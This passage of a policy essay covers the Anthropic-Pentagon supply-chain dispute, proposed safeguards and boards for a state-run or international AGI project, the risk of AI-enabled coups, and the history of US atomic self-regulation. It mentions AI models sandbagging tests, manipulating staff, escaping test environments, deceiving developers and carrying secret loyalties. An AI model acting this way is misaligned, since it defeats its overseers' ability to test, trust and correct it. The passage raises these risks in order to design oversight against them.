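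Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not address the free speech question. The word "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious insertion, so she thought Congress meant it to cover similarly hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction must give in to the Secretary or risk being designated a security threat. National Law Review makes the related point that an ordinary software supplier might also qualify as a risk if it can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying.

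Henderson's reading fits the list better. The phrase "any person" gives the majority some support, because Congress could have written "adversary", as it had in the older law. But the majority's reading leaves much more to the Secretary's judgment, because nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

### What has happened since

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, and Lin's judgment against the wider measures still stands. But one valid designation is enough to restrict a contractor's use of Claude in Pentagon work. National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers tools that only indirectly support a defence contract, such as a company's accounting software that uses Claude. Some firms may drop Anthropic altogether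 to be safe.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA). The company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor by default. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

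The court had not decided by 20 November, and no petition to the Supreme Court was publicly known. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on. The two sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

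### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, accepting use of its models for all lawful purposes. The excerpt it published forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI's later surveillance clause is also tied to applicable law. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons applied even where the law allowed the use. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, but he was right that OpenAI's wording gave the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic's did.

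Much less is public about the usage terms that Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth told Amodei that none of the department's many other vendors had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. That suggests they made fewer demands, but it does not show what terms they signed.

### A supplier's veto, or a check on the government?

The Pentagon argues that the government is elected and Anthropic is not, and that commanders need to know in advance that a system will work for any lawful mission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them during an operation to request an exception to a restriction. That would be unworkable during, say, a drone swarm attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. AFPI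 is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

"Veto" is a strong word for a restriction that Anthropic could not monitor or enforce on a deployed model. The Pentagon could have declined to renew the agreement and switched to OpenAI, from which it did buy. Lin stressed that it was free to choose its supplier. The veto argument is more persuasive when a model is deeply embedded in a weapon or when every capable developer insists on the same limit, because the military then has no practical alternative.

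The case for Anthropic's position is that "all lawful uses" offers little protection where the law has not kept up with what AI can do. For example, an agency can buy location records collected by phone apps, and a model could combine millions of them into profiles of ordinary people. Congress wrote few surveillance statutes with that ability in mind. A supplier's refusal can delay such a use and draw attention to it. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms only after a public backlash.

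However, whether a company refuses a government request depends on its values and finances. A developer that refuses to help with mass surveillance today could change its mind under a new chief executive, or refuse to let an agency investigate one of its investors. The department can also replace a reluctant supplier with a more willing one, so refusal is a poor substitute for a statute on surveillance. Refusal is still a more useful check when the company risks losing only the contract, because fewer companies will refuse if they could also lose sales to other defence contractors. The majority would answer that Claude creates the same danger in a contractor's system as in the Pentagon's own.

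### What the rulings leave open for new models

The litigation concerned the use of a model that Anthropic had already built for a wide market. An agency commissioning a new model could specify which requests it may refuse and approve the training plan before work began. The agency would then have difficulty calling a safeguard it had approved "manipulation". If the contract did not mention refusals, a developer that trained them into the model might face the same accusation as Anthropic. An agency with the weights and the right staff could remove the refusals itself, so it would depend less on the developer's consent.

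Neither court decided whether a developer may stop a government training run after a dangerous test result. The majority's reasoning is unfavourable to a developer that does so, because it makes good motives irrelevant to whether a supplier poses a risk. But pausing the development of an unfinished model is different from building limits into a finished product, and a court could treat the pause as an ordinary contract dispute. A contract clause that permits the pause would help the developer.

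Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the government can force a company to train a model or remove its safeguards. In a state-run project the question might not arise, because the government would already hold the model's weights and employ the people who train it, so there would be no outside supplier to refuse.

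## Who could stop or misuse a state-run project?

A state-run project would have no outside supplier that could refuse to cooperate, so it would depend on checks within the government. In the United States, the project's funder, developer, user and regulator could all answer to the President. The President would choose the secretary who ran the project, the defence and intelligence chiefs who used its models, the head of the department that tested them and the attorney general who enforced the law. Congress would approve the money, but the President's budget office would request and release it.

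A company that ignores a dangerous test result risks fines, lawsuits and the loss of customers to a competitor, whereas a government agency has to worry mainly about its own superiors, who may be demanding that it finish the model. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety (the next section covers the commission's record).

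### How a warning would reach the top

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safeguards for a single US government project, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Because she expects engineers to notice a new danger before their managers do, much of her design is meant to get the engineers' warnings to people who can act.

Engineers would have to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list or its "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The choice of factor would greatly affect how often engineers reported. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy was to run new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold scale-up,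 those intervals would produce six, three and two rounds of tests.

The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and a team that estimates risk, so no single manager could hold one back. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of CRITIC, the system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent threat warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

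The list of abilities is the weak point, because somebody in the project has to decide what belongs on it and which tests would detect each ability. A model may develop an ability nobody expected, or deliberately do badly on a test. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the reporting thresholds well below the level that requires a pause. That gives the project more time to respond but does not help with an ability that no test covers.

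An engineer may also think a decision is reckless when no threshold has been crossed. For these cases she proposes a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants. A panel of three, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command, would hear the complaint and rule on it. The engineer could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and could appeal the ruling. In many government dissent channels, leaders only learn that somebody disagrees and need not do much about it.

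Anonymity may be hard to keep in a small team, where the details of a complaint can identify its author. Staff at other agencies have sometimes suffered retaliation for using such channels, even where the rules forbade it. The panel would probably consist of the project's own auditors, so they would need some independence from its head. (A later section deals with legal protection for whistleblowers.)

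### Who could pause a training run

Under this design, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run by contacting a designated senior colleague, who would stop it. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever held it would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who requested the halt might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official within a few more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume.

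Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. She recognises that an employee could use this power to sabotage the project, so she also offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. The stronger version seems worth the risk. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so an unnecessary hour-long halt does little harm, while an ignored warning could do far more. The design relies heavily on the colleague who carries out the halt, because the engineer has no one else to call.

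The President could also order an immediate halt, but only through the same designated person, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks. Nobody would have much reason to contest a short pause. A dispute would be harder to resolve if the President wanted to resume and the board did not.

Some test results would automatically require a pause. The project would need what Hastings-Woodhouse calls "limit evals", which test whether a model can do something catastrophic, such as guide an amateur through the whole process of making a biological weapon. These evals are expensive, and many of the tests in use when she wrote measured much lower levels of ability. She therefore treats failure to develop good tests in time as itself a reason to pause.

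### The board

A technical team would need the board's permission at four points: before training, after the main phase of training, before staff used the model in their own work, and before the model received access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe, and the board would have to approve it by a supermajority. Nuclear regulators work similarly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, expects a reactor's designer to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

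Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody could yet write a complete safety case for a model much more capable than those of 2025. Her rule, if applied strictly, might therefore stop the project before it reached its goal. She accepts this and thinks the United States should be ready to give up on building AGI quickly if it cannot do so safely. A president who had started the project to beat China might disagree.

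She takes the AI board's membership rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons plants. The safety board has up to five expert members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to one party. It can only make recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must answer but may reject. An act of Congress would give the AI board binding power, like the power the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over civilian reactors.

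Finding five suitable people could be difficult. Machine learning experts do not necessarily know about catastrophic risks, and the project might already have hired many of the people who have studied them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking in the government's testing centre and in independent research groups such as METR.

Her board would judge only technical safety, not how the government uses a model, because she wants to avoid giving a few experts power over foreign policy. It could therefore block a model that tried to escape from a test environment, but it would have no clear authority over a reliable, obedient model that the President intended to use against political opponents.

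### Could a president dismiss the board?

Hastings-Woodhouse does not address when a president could remove board members, although the board's independence depends on it. Congress could copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statute, which lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the same kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

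That protection has since weakened. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two members of independent labour and civil service boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. The next month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said the President had given no cause. The administration then asked the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the justices heard in December 2025. Even if ordinary regulators keep some protection, a board that could overrule the President on a national security project would have a weak claim to it. Congress should design the board assuming that a president can dismiss its members.

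Congress could make firing board members less useful to a president by forbidding spending on any large training run the board had not approved. A president who emptied the board would then also stop the project. Replacements would need Senate confirmation, and the Vacancies Act does not let a president fill most such boards with acting members. The spending rule would not help if the Senate confirmed people who approved everything. Congress could not appoint the members itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not choose officials who enforce the law.

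### Auditors and risk estimates

The board would depend on others for information. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. It would also try to break the project's safety methods, because a model can appear well behaved in tests and act differently afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for Afghan reconstruction, with access to records and the power to issue subpoenas.

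The auditors could not stop a training run themselves, and they might miss technical failures because few people have experience in both auditing and AI. An inspector general is also easier to remove than a supermajority of a board. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

Before each of the board's decisions, a separate risk-monitoring team would estimate how likely the next step was to lead to a loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this team to have no other job, because a manager who has to keep the project on schedule has a reason to prefer a low estimate. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, drew a similar distinction between assessing and managing the risks of chemicals. It did not recommend separate staff because the two groups might then communicate badly, a problem Hastings-Woodhouse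 would address with weekly meetings.

No established method exists for making these estimates, and a board that reads "2 per cent" may think the figure rests on more evidence than it does. She suggests that the team might use the project's own models as forecasters, with the board's approval. That could work for questions such as how fast foreign projects are progressing, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the same model was deceiving its developers.

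Fear of foreign progress can also distort judgement within a project. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a separate office track China's progress in AI, so that the people building the model could not inflate the threat to justify going faster.

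### Sharing control with allies

Two other designs give foreign governments a role in the project. This could make the checks on it harder to remove, because a president could dismiss an American board but not the Dutch government.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project and grow in stages until it absorbed the remaining frontier projects. Alongside the partnership, national regulators could eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the regulators' work. Countries without certified regulation would lose the right to import the most advanced chips.

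This subjects the partnership to outside inspection, backed by a sanction. Both the inspection and the sanction would be weakest against the country leading it. American regulators would be approving an American-led project, and a ban on chip imports would have limited force against the country whose companies design most of the chips. The nuclear system has the same gap, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily.

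*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the British research organisation Forethought, sets out exact voting rules. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work.

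The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States or any four founders could block them. Forethought's examples of major decisions include releasing or deploying a model and choosing the values and goals that developers train it to follow. They do not include starting a training run, which suggests that the United States could begin one over everyone else's objections.

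| | Hastings-Woodhouse | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the project | The US government | The United States, allies and companies | An international body with a US majority |
| Who can refuse permission | An expert board | National regulators, in time | Four founding governments, on major decisions |
| Outside means of stopping it | None beyond ordinary law and budgets | Loss of access to advanced chips | Shutdown switches available to every founder's leaders |
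| Main gap | The President may be able to replace the board | The leading country is the hardest to punish | The leading country hosts half the data centres |

The founders would also split the encrypted model weights among themselves, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full set. This is meant to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. It is a more serious check than an advisory committee, but it depends on technology that nobody has proved at this scale. Another weakness is that half the computers available to run the model would be on American soil.

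Forethought tentatively prefers this arrangement to a purely American project, but concedes that it would be more bureaucratic and that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. The United States would also have to accept limits on its own power, which Forethought argues it might do in return for shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips.

### How leaders could misuse a project

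These safeguards mostly address accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse does ask the project to prepare for people inside it trying to seize power, with responses such as emergency shutdowns or even military intervention. But military intervention would be little use if the commander-in-chief were behind the attempt, and she leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power has so far needed many other people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. Their refusal can defeat a coup, as in Moscow in August 1991, when special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

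Advanced AI could remove this check, the paper argues, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems no longer needs their consent. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. The paper identifies three ways in which AI raises the risk:

- *Open loyalty to a leader.* A head of government or military commander could replace staff with systems built to obey that person instead of the law or the institution.
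- *Secret loyalty.* The head of an AI project could have a model trained to serve hidden interests, and the model could pass its tests and go into wide use before anyone noticed.
- *Exclusive access.* A few officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and gain a large advantage in areas such as strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons research.

In a state-run project, the same small group might control the training, the tests and access to the finished model. The project can also keep its models secret because it can rely on its budget, whereas a commercial developer usually has to sell its best models to earn money, which spreads their abilities more widely.

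The argument depends on some uncertain assumptions. AI systems would have to be good enough to do the work of most soldiers and officials, and governments would have to put them in charge of that work. Other countries, companies or parts of the same government might have comparable systems they could use to resist. But even without a takeover, a president could misuse a much less capable model to monitor journalists or find pretexts for investigating opponents, and the staff who might once have objected would be less involved in the work.

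The proposed safeguards follow from the three risks. Developers and governments should adopt rules requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Independent experts should examine models and their training for hidden loyalties. Several institutions should have access to the most capable models, so that legislatures and courts do not have to rely on what the executive tells them. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, to limit the damage if one is compromised.

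Some of these proposals conflict with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and with the D.C. Circuit's ruling on trained refusals. A model that refused only illegal orders might satisfy both sides in principle, but in an emergency the executive's own lawyers would probably decide which orders were illegal. Giving more institutions access to the model also gives spies more places to steal it from. Tests for hidden loyalties are at an early stage, so a clean result would be weak evidence that none exist.

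### One project or several?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson asked whether Western countries should combine their efforts. Supporters of a merger hope it would reduce racing, in which developers neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

A single project would have no Western competitor, although its own teams might still compete. The gain from removing that competition could be smaller than it appears, because regulation can also slow a race between companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

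The effect on China is harder to predict. The United States could gain a longer lead by pooling its chips, which would give it time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a US president who had justified merging US projects as a way to win the race would find a pause politically awkward.

A single project could also be easier or harder to secure than several smaller ones. It would have fewer systems to defend and could get the best protection the government has. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings than the smaller projects combined.

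Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With one project, no rival has the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, the public has less access to advanced AI, and the developer becomes more closely tied to the government. Rules could offset some of this, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But once the project was very powerful, it would follow those rules only if it chose to, whereas a company has to keep selling to survive. Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

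A common objection is that each extra project is another chance for somebody to build a model that nobody can control. If one such mistake would be catastrophic, a single careful developer is safer than five, even if four of the five are also careful. People who most fear an uncontrollable model therefore have a reason to want fewer projects, provided the remaining one is careful, while those who mainly fear the people in charge have a reason to want more.

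### Bostrom's double veto

A possible compromise is to leave development to private companies and have the government set the rules. Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government could still block an unsafe model, or pause development until a company met the government's safety standards.

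Bostrom argues that having a private company develop the AI creates "a kind of dual veto", because a plan would need the support of both the company and the government. In a state-run project, it would need only the government's. He also expects a private company to be more open than a project run by security agencies, since it operates under established company law and has to deal with courts, investors and the public.

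Events in 2026 provided a rough test of the government's veto and the company's. The government's clearly works, since Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted new models under official pressure. The company's was much weaker, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. When several companies are capable of doing the work, one company's refusal blocks a project only if the others also refuse.

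Bostrom also considers the case of a single company. Its refusal would matter more, but the government would have a stronger reason to overcome it. He lists many tools the government could use, including its power as the main customer, security clearances and the Defense Production Act. He thinks AGI companies could be easier to nationalise than arms manufacturers, because they would make enormous profits and have few employees to defend them.

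His remedies are meant to make it harder for the government to coerce the company. The government could promise in laws and treaties not to seize the company. Wealthy and influential shareholders would have a reason to oppose a seizure. The company could put some data centres abroad, and a group of foreign countries could hold keys that, used together, would shut down the American ones.

The shareholders are the most believable of these protections because they need no new law. However, they care mainly about the company's value, which a large government contract for a surveillance system might increase. Congress can repeal a promise it made in a statute. The foreign keys would be a stronger guarantee, but the Pentagon seems unlikely to rely on computers that other countries could switch off.

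A double veto also does nothing when both parties want to skip a test, just as an agency and a company can agree to drop a safety clause from a contract. Private ownership still allows a group of people to refuse a government in public, go to court and keep their jobs, which a state-run project does not. Anthropic refused publicly and went to court, where it won one of its two cases. This is a useful check on a government, though much weaker than an equal veto.

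### Is state control worth the risk?

Security is the best argument for a state-run project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that developers may be unable to protect model weights from well-resourced states without government help. RAND defines five levels of security, and Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A state-run project could use secure government buildings and vetted staff from the start. But a government can also protect private laboratories or set standards for them without running them, so the finding supports government involvement more than ownership.

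A state-run project could also follow one set of rules for pausing development without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. This benefit depends on the government closing or restricting private projects, because adding a state project alongside them would create another competitor.

Supporters also argue that the public should control a technology this powerful, because citizens can vote out a president but not a chief executive. Bostrom replies that an American project would exclude the roughly 96 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. He estimates that it would distribute influence less equally than global share ownership does, with a Gini coefficient (where 1 is total inequality) of about 0.96, compared with 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison slightly favours shareholders, because large investors would have most of the votes, while every American citizen has one. Elections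 are also a slow check on a secret programme, because voters cannot punish a decision until they hear about it.

Adam Thierer rejects state control altogether in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He groups full nationalisation with public shareholdings and profit-sharing deals because all rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In his view, competition shows which ideas work because many companies can try and fail, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He expects less innovation as a result and also sees a danger to free speech. He would rather address AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

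The objection about innovation is persuasive for most uses of AI, because a single project might commit to the wrong technical approach with nobody outside it to show that another worked better. It is less persuasive for the most dangerous training runs, where many supporters of a single project want slower progress. Thierer also groups very different arrangements together, even though a small public shareholding gives officials far less control than a state-run project does.

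His concern about speech applies more directly to a state-run project. A government that trained the main model people used for news and advice could influence what they read without passing a censorship law. Private developers can bias their models too, but their users can switch to a competitor. A state-run project would therefore be less dangerous if private developers kept operating alongside it, though this would give up much of the hoped-for reduction in racing.

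## What did the American atomic programme show about a state regulating itself?

The United States has already developed one dangerous technology under state ownership. The Army ran the atomic bomb project from 1942, and a civilian commission took it over in 1947. Both owned the plants and hired companies and universities to operate them, an arrangement that most national laboratories still use. For roughly four decades, the weapons plants had almost no outside safety regulation.

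### Paying for the Manhattan Project

In December 1942 President Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants, part of an investment that eventually exceeded $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress had not voted any money for an atomic bomb. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the War Department used money Congress had given the Army Corps of Engineers, and more from a budget heading called "Expediting Production".

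By 1944 officials wanted to move faster and needed more money. They told a few congressional leaders about the bomb and asked them to hide $800 million under the same heading. Seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson. One senator was invited to the secret briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let his staff know where he was going.

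Other members of Congress noticed the spending. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wartime waste, wanted to visit the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. The War Department refused, and he learned about the bomb only after he became president. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, threatened in February 1945 to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel that eminent scientists supported the project and that he, Patterson, did not know its nature. Patterson then recommended showing Engel a rough list of costs for land, housing and roads, which he expected would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues eventually toured the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

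A wartime Congress might well have approved the bomb if more members had known about it. But the members who asked questions could at best check whether the Army was overpaying for houses, and could not ask what would happen to the radioactive waste. The secrecy was also more effective against Congress than against the Soviet Union, which had a spy, Klaus Fuchs, at Los Alamos. Aftergood (2014), an expert on government secrecy, counted more than 1,500 leak investigations during the Manhattan Project and described it as a template for later secret programmes, with hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

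### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

After the war, the War Department drafted a bill to create a powerful commission in charge of all atomic energy. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945 with Truman's support. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the plan as military control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the House that the commission needed sweeping powers to prevent misuse.

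Many of the project's scientists disagreed. According to the American Physical Society, the four main sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Some senators also objected to sending the bill to the Military Affairs Committee, because that would imply that atomic energy was only a weapon. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee and became its chairman.

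Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill in November, and in December McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed it because he thought it weak on security and wanted more military members. He also preferred part-time commissioners because he expected that more eminent people would accept the job. Truman signed an amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. Congress had tightened the bill's secrecy rules and given the armed forces a liaison committee whose objections could reach the President.

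The scientists had won the argument for civilian control. But neither bill gave an outside body power to regulate safety at the commission's own plants, so the civilians would supervise themselves, as the Army had.

### A powerful committee in Congress

The 1946 act created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The joint committee, drawn from both chambers, had exclusive jurisdiction over atomic bills, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee could also see secret data that other committees could not.

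The joint committee used its knowledge mostly to push the programme forward. Observers credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with most of the progress in civilian nuclear power. A committee that wanted more bombs and reactors had little reason to slow the AEC down over safety. Other members of Congress could not easily challenge the committee because they lacked the information.

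Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. The US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter still requires the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep Congress informed, now through the ordinary committees with jurisdiction over their work. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

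### One agency with three jobs

When the AEC took over in January 1947, it owned the plants and the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Contractors, including General Electric at Hanford and the University of California at Los Alamos, did most of the work. There was no private nuclear industry to regulate.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors if they had an AEC licence. It also required the AEC to encourage nuclear power. The same agency therefore built weapons, promoted a new industry and decided whether that industry's reactors were safe.

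These jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers wrote that they had too little information to be confident it would be safe there. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the advice private. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish such advice, in the same law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though the accident did not harm the public.

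The conflict also affected research. The division that developed new reactors controlled the money for safety research, and its director prioritized a new reactor design. In hearings that began in 1972, researchers at the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work in the larger reactors that utilities were ordering. The AEC could not reassure the public by pointing to an independent regulator.

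### Why the 1974 split left out the weapons sites

In October 1974 Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the AEC. Critics of the AEC's conflicting jobs wanted a separate regulator, and after the 1973 oil embargo many members of Congress also wanted a single agency for energy research. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors. A research agency received the laboratories and weapons plants, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

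The NRC got authority over a few of the research agency's facilities, such as demonstration power reactors and some waste stores, but none over weapons production. Under the 1954 act, plants that contractors built or ran for the AEC needed no licence, and Congress kept that exemption. In 1974 Congress was mainly concerned with commercial reactors, many of them near cities. Public licensing hearings would also have been awkward for secret plants with military deadlines.

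A utility needed a licence for its reactor, but the chemical company DuPont did not need one for the reactors it ran for the government at Savannah River in South Carolina. A contractor that trained a frontier model at a federal laboratory could be in a similar position today, since a US state probably could not apply its AI law there.

Self-regulation worked poorly at Savannah River. In 1988 congressional committees released a DuPont memo listing about 30 serious reactor incidents over three decades, most of which the public had never heard about. Department of Energy officials in Washington said they had not known about them either. DuPont, the contractor, had recorded its problems carefully, but nobody outside the programme had the authority to demand the records.

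### Contamination and its cost

Hanford made plutonium from 1944 to 1987. Its 177 underground tanks hold roughly 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste, and the Department of Energy suspects that more than a third of the tanks have leaked. In 1983 the department disclosed that a weapons plant at Oak Ridge had lost or could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury, some of which had reached a local creek.

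In fiscal year 2024 the Department of Energy estimated the future cost of its environmental clean-up at $544 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. More than $417 billion of this was for the office that cleans up after weapons production and government nuclear research. That office's estimate rose from $163 billion in 2011 to $406 billion in 2020, while its annual budget grew from $5.7 billion to $7.5 billion, Weapons Complex Monitor reported. At the 2020 rate of spending, the work would take 54 years even if the estimate stopped rising.

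GAO, the congressional auditor, thinks the office's figures may underestimate some of its largest projects. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) asked for more accurate cost and schedule information. One clean-up activity could cost $177 billion.

A strict regulator would not have prevented all of this. Making plutonium produces dangerous waste under any rules, and the wartime engineers were in a hurry. But the plants put off dealing with the waste for decades after the war. The NRC makes a commercial operator show that it can pay to dismantle its reactor, whereas the weapons plants had no such duty and could leave the bill to later taxpayers.

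#### The radiation experiments

In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments after press reports about Cold War research. The committee reported in October 1995 that the federal government had sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments on people between 1944 and 1974 (*The Human Radiation Experiments*, 1996). Most used very small doses of radioactive tracers, which doctors follow through the body.

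Some were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, nearly all without their consent, to learn how the body gets rid of it. The Manhattan Project, which began the injections, wanted the information to set safety limits for its own workers. In 1947 the AEC's general manager wrote that researchers needed patients' consent, but the committee found little evidence that the agency had passed the rule on to its researchers or enforced it. The same year an AEC official ordered staff to keep secret any documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

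The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Final Report* (1995) also covers deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. In December 1949 Hanford released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind did not find out until 1986. The committee also criticised the government's treatment of uranium miners. Officials had studied the miners' health for years without requiring ventilation in the mines or adequately warning the men, and at least several hundred died of lung cancer.

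The committee, quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), thought that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. Secrecy certainly delayed public scrutiny. The AEC had a consent rule in 1947, but the public did not learn how badly it had worked until almost half a century later.

### Two late repairs

The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 drew attention to a reactor at Hanford that also used graphite. Two years later Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose membership rules Hastings-Woodhouse borrowed for her AI board. The nuclear board's experts can inspect the weapons plants and demand reports, but they can only recommend changes. Energy secretaries have accepted most recommendations at least in part, which suggests that having to explain a refusal publicly has some effect.

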